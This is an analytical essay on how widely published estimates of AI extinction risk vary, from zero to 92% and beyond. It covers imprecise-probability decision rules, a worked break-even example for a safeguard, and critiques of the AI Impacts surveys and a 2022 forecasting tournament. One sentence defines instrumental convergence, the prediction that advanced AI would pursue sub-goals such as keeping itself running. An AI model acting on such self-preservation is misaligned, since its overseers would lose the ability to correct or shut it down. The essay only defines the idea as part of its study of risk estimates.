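# How wide published estimates of AI extinction risk are, and what decision rules recommend when the range runs from near zero to near certainty

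## Sets of probabilities and when a bound says almost nothing

Researchers, forecasters and public figures have published probabilities that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, ranging from exactly zero to above 99%. A government or foundation deciding whether to pay for protection would normally want a single probability. In the standard theory of rational choice, a person calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products, then chooses the option with the highest total. People who cannot settle on one number can instead use an approach called imprecise probability, in which they keep a set of probabilities and compare the options under all of them.

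Suppose a decision-maker sees no good ground for preferring one expert to another on AI extinction, and therefore admits every expert's probability. If the lowest is 10^-11, or one in a hundred billion, and the highest is 0.999, the range includes nearly every number anyone might propose, so it rules out almost nothing. We call this range the working interval. Since some people answer exactly zero, it has a variant whose lower end is 0.

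### The case for a set

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. It is often interpreted as a betting rate. Someone with credence 0.2 in rain will pay anything below 0.2 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and will sell the same ticket for anything above 0.2. Strict Bayesians hold that a rational person must have exactly one credence for every claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates why this is awkward, using the example of global warming of more than four degrees by 2080. Perhaps the right credence is 0.75, but it is hard to see what evidence could favour 0.75 over 0.75001.

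In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) complained that Bayesians confuse two reasons for giving a range of probabilities. The first is that a person has a definite credence but can't measure it precisely, much as someone with a definite weight may own a bad scale. The second is that the person judges any definite number to be "unwarranted and arbitrary" given the evidence. Only the second reason breaks with Bayesian doctrine. On Levi's view, each probability in the set is permissible for computing expected utilities, and none is a guess at a hidden true credence. The decision-maker who admits all the experts' numbers is in this second position, because those numbers are rival judgements about AI. Averaging them as if they differed only through measurement error would hide the disagreement.

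A set of priors is a collection of probability assignments, all treated as admissible, used in place of a single one. One argument for using a set comes from the philosopher James Joyce, who distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. A coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses deserves credence 0.5 in heads. A coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed also seems to deserve 0.5, by symmetry, though no evidence supports that number. A single probability represents the two coins identically, but a set can represent the first by 0.5 alone and the second by every value from 0 to 1.

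Levi uses an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn with thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. If the set gives red a probability of one third and lets black range from zero to two thirds, each choice is best under some probability in the set, and Levi sees nothing irrational in making both.

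When experts disagree, Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, takes the lowest value any expert gives as the lower bound and the highest as the upper bound. The result is the most precise model that every expert could accept, because it keeps only the bets they would all take. *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, a mathematical paper on a generalisation of Walley's theory, likewise treats taking the experts' minimum as a prudent way to pool their opinions.

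One reply from defenders of single probabilities is that a person can suspend judgement by spreading probability as evenly as possible over the outcomes. The probability of extinction then depends on how the person divides up the outcomes. With two possibilities, extinction and survival, an even spread gives extinction one half. If the person splits survival into survival with humans in control and survival without, extinction gets one third, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

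Adam Elga's objection, that sets of probabilities can permit someone to turn down a sure gain, is harder to dismiss. In his example, someone is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, yet someone whose credence in heads runs from 0 to 1 may find it permissible to refuse each. Elga concluded that credences should be sharp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others found a decision rule for sets that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga conceded the point in an erratum, though the same rule has odd consequences in other problems. The dispute is therefore now largely about how people should choose with sets, rather than whether sets are legitimate.

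### From a set to an interval

Levi also held that a set of priors should be convex, meaning that it should contain every weighted average of its members. The set of all weighted averages of some probability assignments is called their convex hull. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi argued that someone torn between two probabilities should not rule out possible compromises in advance, and he took these compromises to be the weighted averages. The supplement adds that he never made very clear why only this kind of average should count.

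For a yes-or-no event the hull is easy to picture. Give weight w to the expert at 0.999 and the remaining weight to the expert at 10^-11:

w × 0.999 + (1 − w) × 10^-11

As w moves from 0 to 1, this expression passes through every number between the two experts' estimates. The hull is the interval from the lowest estimate to the highest, however many estimates, if any, fall between them, so a probability of 0.3 is admissible even if no expert gave it.

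Adding averages of the experts' probabilities to the set can change a decision. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) points out that an option may be best under some average of the experts' probabilities without being best under any expert's own. This can happen only with at least three options. For instance, a moderate option might beat two extreme ones only at moderate probabilities. With two options, if the first is better under every expert's probabilities, it is also better under every average of them.

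Averaging has another drawback when there is more than one event. Suppose one expert gives each of two events probability 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both regard the events as independent. Their equal average gives each event probability 1/2, so if the events were still independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. The average instead gives 5/18, the mean of 1/9 and 4/9, so it loses the independence that both experts agreed on. This matters for extinction estimates made by multiplying a chain of probabilities, but not where the only question is whether extinction happens.

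The lower end of the interval is the event's lower probability, the smallest probability that the set gives it, and the upper end is its upper probability, the largest. (If the set approaches an end without reaching it, mathematicians use the limit.) The upper probability of extinction equals 1 minus the lower probability of survival. A person with the working interval would bet on extinction only at a price below 10^-11 and against it only at a price above 0.999. At every price in between, either choice may be reasonable. No one could collect on a winning bet on extinction, but Walley regards buying and selling gambles as somewhat artificial and allows the numbers to get their meaning from other decisions, such as whether to pay for a safeguard.

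Two numbers are enough here only because the event is yes-or-no. With three outcomes, they can lose information. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives the example of a football match. Someone judges that a win is no more likely than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. Those judgements fix lower and upper probabilities for all three results, but some probability assignments within those bounds break the judgements. Information would be lost in the same way if someone thought AI was more likely to take control from humanity than to kill everyone, but reported only an interval for each.

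An interval is vacuous if it runs from 0 to 1 and so excludes nothing. Walley uses this interval to model complete ignorance. An interval is near-vacuous if it excludes almost nothing, as the working interval does.

### Width and log-odds

The obvious measure of imprecision is width, the upper probability minus the lower. The working interval has a width of 0.99899999999, and the maximum is 1. When the bounds come from experts, Walley interprets width as how much the experts disagree, but he cautions that imprecision in general can reflect either scarce or conflicting information. A decision-maker who knows nothing may therefore have the same interval as one who has heard two confident experts contradict each other.

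Width is also a poor measure of disagreement near zero, because it counts only the arithmetic difference between probabilities. If one expert estimates the probability of extinction at 10^-11 and another at 0.001, their estimates differ by slightly less than 0.001, about the same as 0.5 and 0.501, but the second estimate is a hundred million times the first. Log-odds show this kind of disagreement more clearly. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, a difference of one unit in log-odds is a factor of ten in the odds.

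| Interval | Width | Log-odds at the two ends | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.501 | 0.001 | 0 and 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10^-11 to 0.001 | just under 0.001 | −11 and −3 | 8 |
| 0.01 to 0.999 | 0.989 | −2 and 3 | 5 |
| 10^-11 to 0.999 | just under 0.999 | −11 and 3 | 14 |
| 0 to 0.999 | 0.999 | minus infinity and 3 | infinite |

Raising the lower end of the working interval from 10^-11 to 0.01 narrows the interval by only about 0.01, but it removes nine of the fourteen factors of ten between the odds at its two ends (log-odds are rounded).

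The choice of scale also matters when splitting the difference. The ordinary average of 10^-11 and 0.999 is about 0.5, while averaging their base-10 log-odds gives −4, a probability of about one in ten thousand. Both are respectable ways to find a middle, but their results differ by a factor of five thousand, which gives some support to Levi's charge of arbitrariness.

Log-odds also make it easier to track the effect of evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. On the log-odds scale, this multiplication becomes addition, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for extinction would move the ends of the working interval from −11 and 3 to −8 and 6, leaving its width at 14. Evidence that all the experts read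 the same way therefore shifts the interval without narrowing it. Raising the lower end to 1% would take a likelihood ratio of about a billion.

If the lower end of an interval is exactly 0, ordinary evidence cannot raise it, because zero multiplied by any finite ratio is zero. When the interval runs from 0 to 1, such evidence changes neither end, a problem that philosophers call belief inertia. Walley accepted this as a consequence of modelling total ignorance, and thought that priors merely close to vacuous could still lead to reasonable conclusions. Moving the lower end from 0 to 10^-11 barely changes the interval's width, but it makes learning from evidence possible in principle.

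### A measure that might be worth its cost

Whether an interval is too wide to be useful depends on the choice at hand. Let p be the probability of extinction if nobody acts, and L the loss if it happens. A protective measure costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk. Without the measure the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is c + (1 − r)pL. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

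rpL − c

which is positive exactly when p is above c/(rL). That threshold is the break-even probability, at which the measure is exactly worth its cost.

If L is 8 billion lives, roughly everyone now alive, and the measure removes one millionth of the risk at a cost equivalent to 100 lives, then rL is 8,000 lives and the break-even probability is 100/8,000, or 1.25%. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% expects the measure to save 400 lives, while someone who puts it at 0.1% expects it to save 8.

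Counting future generations makes L larger, and a tenfold increase in L lowers the break-even probability to 0.125%. If the measure works half as well, the break-even probability doubles to 2.5%. Holding r fixed across the whole set is a simplification. Someone may put the probability of extinction at 0.999 because they expect every safeguard to fail, and r should be smaller for that person.

Under every probability in the working interval, the measure is worth buying if it costs less than 80 cents and not worth buying if it costs more than about 80 billion dollars. These limits are the values of 8,000 × 10^-11 (0.00000008) lives and 7,992 lives, at an illustrative rate of ten million dollars a life. At any price in between, the interval does not settle the decision, because the answer depends on which of its probabilities is used.

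*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six rules for choosing in that situation. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, concentrates on three, all of which reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set has one member. Maxmin expected utility, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. E-admissibility, Levi's rule, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. Maximality, which Walley appears to endorse, permits an option unless one rival has higher expected utility under every probability in the set.

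### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

The loss L in the example is the loss from extinction, meaning that no humans are left. Published estimates of AI risk often concern other outcomes. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently and severely loses control over its future. This could happen with everyone still alive, so a loss counted in deaths does not capture it. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years. If the measure in the example removed the same fraction of that risk, it would break even at a probability of 12.5% instead of 1.25%, assuming the minimum of 800 million deaths.

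A probability for one outcome also can't stand in for the probability of another. "Extinction or disempowerment" is at least as probable as extinction alone, and someone who gives the pair 10% may put nearly all of it on disempowerment. Extinction within five years would count as a catastrophe, but extinction through a slow decline in births might never meet the definition of one.

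## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It has not released the 2024 results, so the newest figures in the series date from October 2023. In October 2025 its *FAQ*, a long reply to critics, described the 2024 results as "coming soon", but its blog had listed none by January 2026.

Researchers' opinions may have changed since 2023, so answers from that year shouldn't be read as current. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and about 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The two questions are too different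 for a comparison of the results to show how much opinion changed.

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2022 invitations went to a random half of the previous year's authors and that 738 people took part, a response rate of 17%. For 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. It wrote to every author whose address it could find, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. The 2016 rate was somewhat higher.

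### Four questions about the worst outcomes

In 2023, nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines "will at some point exist" and say how "positive or negative" they expected the "overall impact" on humanity to be "in the long run". They answered by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The three between them were a mostly good outcome, a roughly neutral one and a mostly bad one. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the full wording.

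That question leaves open what counts as extremely bad, so in 2022 AI Impacts added two that mention extinction more directly, and in 2023 it added one more. Each respondent got one of them at random. All begin "What probability do you put on", and all have the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only the cause and the deadline vary:

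- "future AI advances" causing that outcome, with no deadline;
- "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it, with no deadline;
- "future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years".

The table combines the medians and means from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) with the shares that Grace and colleagues report.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
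|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A median of 5% means that the middle estimate in the group was a 5% chance of disaster, not that 5% of researchers expect one.

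The median and mean estimates were both higher for extinction caused by losing control of advanced AI than for extinction caused by AI advances in general. They should have been lower, because the first event is a case of the second. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, and chance may explain part of the gap. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and the likelier explanation is that mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong makes extinction easier to imagine.

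The first two rows of the table present a similar puzzle. The mean was 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming that very powerful machines will exist, but 16.2% when AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment alone. "Extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the assumption should, if anything, raise the risk. A respondent could defend both answers by expecting weaker AI systems to do the damage. The format of the first question probably matters too, because someone dividing 100% among five outcomes can raise the worst one only by lowering another.

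### From zero to at least 50%

News coverage of these surveys usually reports only the median, which doesn't show the range. Grace and colleagues don't report the lowest answer, highest answer or quartiles for any of the four questions. They have put the anonymised responses online, so anyone can compute these figures, and the published results already put limits on some of them.

Some respondents answered exactly zero, and AI Impacts refers to "a lot of the 0% and 1% entries". In 2023, 64% of respondents gave a probability above zero to both the "extremely good" and the "extremely bad" outcome, so at most 36% gave zero to "extremely bad".

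AI Impacts reports that 3% of respondents in 2016 gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 50% or more. In 2022, 9% did, or about 50 of the 559 researchers who answered. The published figures therefore show a range from 0 to at least 50%, but not how far above 50% the highest answer lies.

For 2023 the mean limits how many people can have been that pessimistic. About 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5%, including the 38% who gave at least 10%. Even if all of them had given the lowest number consistent with this, they would have contributed 4.8 percentage points to the mean:

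0.38 × 10 + 0.20 × 5 = 4.8

The mean was 9%, which leaves 4.2 points to account for. Moving one respondent in a hundred from 10% to 50% uses up 0.4 of a point, so at most about 10% of respondents could have answered 50% or more, or 12% allowing for rounding. The lower quartile was below 5%, since 42% of respondents answered below that. By the same reasoning, the upper quartile was between 10% and just under 30%.

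| "Extremely bad" outcome, 2023 | What the published figures imply |
|---|---|
| Lower quartile | Below 5% |
| Median | 5% |
| Upper quartile | Between 10% and just under 30% |
| Share at exactly 0 | At most 36% |
| Share at 50% or more | At most about 12% |

Answers to the question about AI advances have a longer upper tail. Half the respondents answered 5% or less, but the mean was 16.2%, so the 47% who answered 10% or more must have averaged at least 28%.

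The median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the higher estimates became more common and then less so. The share of respondents who gave 50% or more tripled between 2016 and 2022. From 2022 to 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The wider pool of venues in 2023 probably doesn't explain that fall, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two conferences answered much like the rest. They also cite a different team's 2019 survey of authors from those two conferences, in which the median for the "extremely bad" outcome was only 2%.

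### Very small probabilities

An answer of 0% in these surveys is weak evidence that the respondent thinks the probability is exactly zero. A researcher who thinks the chance of an extremely bad outcome is one in a million would have to enter 0.0001% for that outcome and make the other four add up to 99.9999% to report this exactly. The form apparently accepted fractions, since one subgroup's median for a different outcome was 12.75%. But few people filling in five boxes that must total 100% will be that precise, and the natural entries are 0% and 1%.

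AI Impacts accepts that many of the zeros and ones may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correctly replies that this hardly affects the median or the mean. Replacing every 0 with 0.0001% leaves the median at 5% and changes the mean by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. But this rounding matters a great deal for the range, because credences of 1%, 10^-11 and exactly 0 are very far apart in log-odds and could all appear in the data as the same 0 or 1.

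Whole-number answers also limit how much disagreement a survey can record. The odds at 1% and 99% differ by about four orders of magnitude, whereas the odds at the two ends of the working interval differ by fourteen. If respondents answer only in whole percentages, a survey can produce the variant of the working interval with 0 at the lower end, but not the working interval itself, whatever they believe.

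Critics also worry about the middle of the distribution, where people who say 5% may mean something far smaller. They cite an experiment in which members of the public gave answers nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% and who wants to enter a whole number would pick 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would pick 5. If 5% meant a tiny number, it would also be unclear what the many answers of 10% and 50% meant. This argument is convincing for the median, but it implies that the lowest answers are unreliable.

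### Extinction, disempowerment and the condition

None of the four questions is about extinction alone, so each answer gives only an upper limit on that respondent's probability of extinction, which could be as low as zero. The surveys show that probabilities for outcomes as bad as extinction range from 0 to at least 50%, but they do not show that any respondent gave extinction itself a high probability.

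In March 2023, AI Impacts guessed that much of the "extremely bad" answer referred to disasters on the scale of extinction, because the direct questions had produced similar medians. But the direct questions also cover disempowerment, so the similar medians don't distinguish it from extinction. By October 2025, AI Impacts was warning that summarising the results as "risk of extinction" can mislead. It noted that some respondents had written in outcomes other than extinction, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

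Whether a protective measure is worth buying can depend on how respondents split their answers between extinction and disempowerment. The measure in the worked example breaks even at an extinction probability of 1.25%. A researcher who gives the median answer of 5% and assigns a quarter of it to extinction is exactly at that break-even point. If they assign only a tenth of it to extinction, the measure isn't worth buying as protection against extinction, although it might still be worth buying if it also prevented disempowerment.

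Respondents to the "extremely bad" question had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so their answers are conditional probabilities. The overall probability of an extremely bad outcome from such machines is the answer multiplied by the probability that anyone ever builds them. For example, a researcher who answers 5% but thinks there is a 40% chance that such machines will ever be built has an overall probability of 2%. The three direct questions are about future AI and don't include this condition, though one of them has a deadline of a hundred years.

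Some researchers reject the instruction to assume high-level machine intelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey and objected to both this instruction and the survey's framing.

### The people who did not answer

Dietterich's refusal illustrates the main criticism of the surveys. If researchers who find the subject far-fetched ignore the invitation and those who worry about it reply, the results will exaggerate the field's concern. The response rate was 15%, which is low enough to allow a large bias. Among respondents, 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10%. Among all invited researchers, the share could be anywhere from about 6%, if no non-respondent would have done so, to about 91%, if every non-respondent would have.

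AI Impacts replies that such extreme cases are implausible. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and most of what they could see before leaving did not concern extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who stopped early were all the least worried in the group, the median estimate would still be 5%.

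That last argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished. In the equivalent worst case, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, and that median could easily be below 5%.

AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. Together, these results are good evidence that the headline figure was not the result of surveying mostly people who were already interested in and worried about AI risk.

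It is less useful against the opposite bias, where sceptics refuse to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had not taken part. Only twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI. AI Impacts suggests that such reasons might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks even that is unlikely, and it expects the effect on the results to be small.

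AI Impacts' own figures allow a check. Suppose that some fraction of non-respondents would have answered below 5% on "extremely bad" outcomes, and that the rest would have answered as the respondents did. The median for everyone invited stays at 5% if that fraction is 10%, but drops below 5% once it passes about 16%, or roughly one in six. Two out of twelve volunteers is also one in six. Twelve is far too few to estimate the fraction, but the margin is thinner than AI Impacts' confident tone suggests.

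Comparing respondents with non-respondents helps only a little in judging whether non-response biased the results. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia responded less often and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, which would bias the result downwards. These comparisons cannot show whether sceptics were less likely to respond than other people with the same job and background.

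Another complaint is that the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, might have welcomed alarming results. AI Impacts answers that it had little reason to please anyone because money for this work has been easy to find, and that it spent much of its funding paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

All of this matters less for the range than for the median. Answers from the missing 85% could move the median a long way, but they could only widen the range or leave it unchanged, because some respondents have already given answers of 0 and others have given answers above 50%.

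### Different groups, different answers

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that few of the answers focused on existential threats. AI Impacts criticises the survey's methods, citing its 4% response rate.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a person can think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about something already happening. In AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario listed. An open question measures what comes to mind first and doesn't produce a probability, so it can't be used to set either end of a range.

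People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026, ahead of a summit on existential security, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The closest question in the 2023 survey, which asked about the next 100 years, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

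The surveys were taken more than two years apart, and the later one counts only attendees who agreed to share their answers. Selection is a larger problem, because people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity have an unusually strong reason to make a career of preventing it. The median among safety leaders would therefore be high even if studying the subject changed nobody's mind. Selection has the opposite effect among ordinary AI researchers, since someone who thought the technology had a one in three chance of ending in catastrophe might well avoid building it.

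Experts may also disagree because some know the arguments less well than others. In a 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The experts least familiar with ideas like this were also the least concerned, so the survey paper recommends that safety researchers start by explaining their basic concepts.

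The correlation fits that recommendation, but it could also arise because people who doubt the danger see no reason to read about it. Grace and colleagues found a similar and equally ambiguous pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. However, 55% of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to teach the arguments to a random group of sceptical experts and see whether their probability estimates rose.

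## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried something close to that experiment. It brought together people who doubt that AI will end humanity and people who fear it might, gave them weeks or months to argue, and recorded whether their estimates moved. It did not choose the participants on either side at random, so neither project can cleanly separate the effect of learning the arguments from the effect of who takes part. But the first project asked about extinction without including disempowerment, and some participants gave probabilities far below 1%.

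### The 2022 tournament

The Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a record of very accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Some accounts, including one that Hadshar wrote with the Institute, give the numbers as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But that account also lists answers from 88 superforecasters on AI extinction, so there must have been more than 80.

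Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed the Institute's research director, who described the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their reasoning at each stage, and wrote about five million words.

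For the AI question, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. This outcome is slightly broader than extinction, because a few thousand people might survive, but much closer to it than the outcomes in the AI Impacts surveys.

Because the Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, it used a method called reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who predicted the others' answers most accurately scored highest. The Institute also gave prizes for good written explanations. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to study the other side's views, but it rewards knowing what others believe, and the others may be wrong. It also does little to discourage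 extreme answers, because a participant who answers 10^-11 can still score well by correctly predicting that most people will say something near 1%.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
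| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. This difference changes the decision in the worked example, where the protective measure costs the equivalent of 100 lives. The measure saves about 30 lives in expectation at the superforecasters' estimate and 240 at the experts'.

Both groups thought catastrophe much more likely than extinction. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction was about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25%. Some participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them all.

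Although superforecasters gave AI extinction a low probability, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers among different risks. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, and only in the survey after the tournament. They seem to have thought that an additional dollar would do more good if spent on AI risk, a judgement about the cost and effectiveness of protection as well as the probability of extinction.

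Confidence intervals around such medians are fairly narrow and easy to misread. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% interval was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and five times for the general existential-risk experts, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. These intervals estimate where the median of a similar group would fall. With 88 answers ranked by size, the standard method puts the ends of the interval at about the 35th and 54th answers, so the most extreme forecasts don't affect it. With 29 answers, they are at about the 9th and 21st. Karger warns against treating the two medians as the limits of what is plausible, since the right answer may not lie between them.

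### Why few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, knowing that nobody could check their forecasts for decades. In support of this, the researchers found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

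Other explanations are more mundane. One participant, commenting on the Institute's announcement, recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that people could work through such complicated arguments in written comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth in reciprocal scoring, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. If this skill carried over to predicting the future, it would be a reason to favour the low numbers. But the top fifth contained only five AI experts, and superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small circle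 of people who often discuss forecasts with one another. The short-run questions that have since resolved don't help to choose between the groups either, because accuracy on them had no clear relation to views about long-run risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely would exist by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% on the tournament question about extinction from AI. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar treats the follow-up answers as forecasts of extinction from AI, but the follow-up question, as quoted, was about "the probability of human extinction" from any cause. The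 superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1% in the tournament, so the change in wording could account for much of their increase.

### From exactly zero to 92%

The medians leave out most of the disagreement. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, analysed 163 individual answers on the risk of AI extinction by 2100. Six superforecasters (about 7% of them) and one of the other 75 participants answered exactly 0.

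Grilo leaves out the zeros and reports the remaining 156 answers as annual risks. Let P be the probability of extinction over the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, and let a be the constant annual risk that would produce it. Humanity survives each year with probability 1 − a and survives all 78 years with probability (1 − a)^78, so

P = 1 − (1 − a)^78

Grilo calculated a from each participant's P, so this formula recovers the original answer even if the participant did not think the risk was the same every year.

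When a is tiny, the result is almost exactly 78 times a. The lowest answer above zero was 1.28 × 10^-13 a year, which gives 10^-11, or 0.000000001%. This is the lower end of the working interval. Multiplying by 78 doesn't work for high risks, because 78 × 3.19%, the highest annual figure, would be 249%. The formula gives

1 − (1 − 0.0319)^78 = 1 − 0.08 = 0.92

so the most pessimistic participant thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about 92% likely.

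| Answers on AI extinction by 2100 | Annual risk | Risk from 2023 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest above zero | 1.28 × 10^-13 | 10^-11 |
| 5th percentile, without zeros | 1.21 × 10^-8 | About one in a million |
| Median, without zeros | 0.0129% | 1% |
| 95th percentile, without zeros | 0.593% | 37% |
| Highest | 3.19% | 92% |

Grilo calls the zeros unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and supposes that the people who gave them meant an extremely small probability. That is plausible, but leaving them out greatly raises the 5th percentile. The seven zeros make up 4.3% of all answers, and including them lowers the 5th percentile to roughly the second-lowest answer above zero, which could be anywhere from 10^-11 to about one in a million. The 95th percentile hardly changes.

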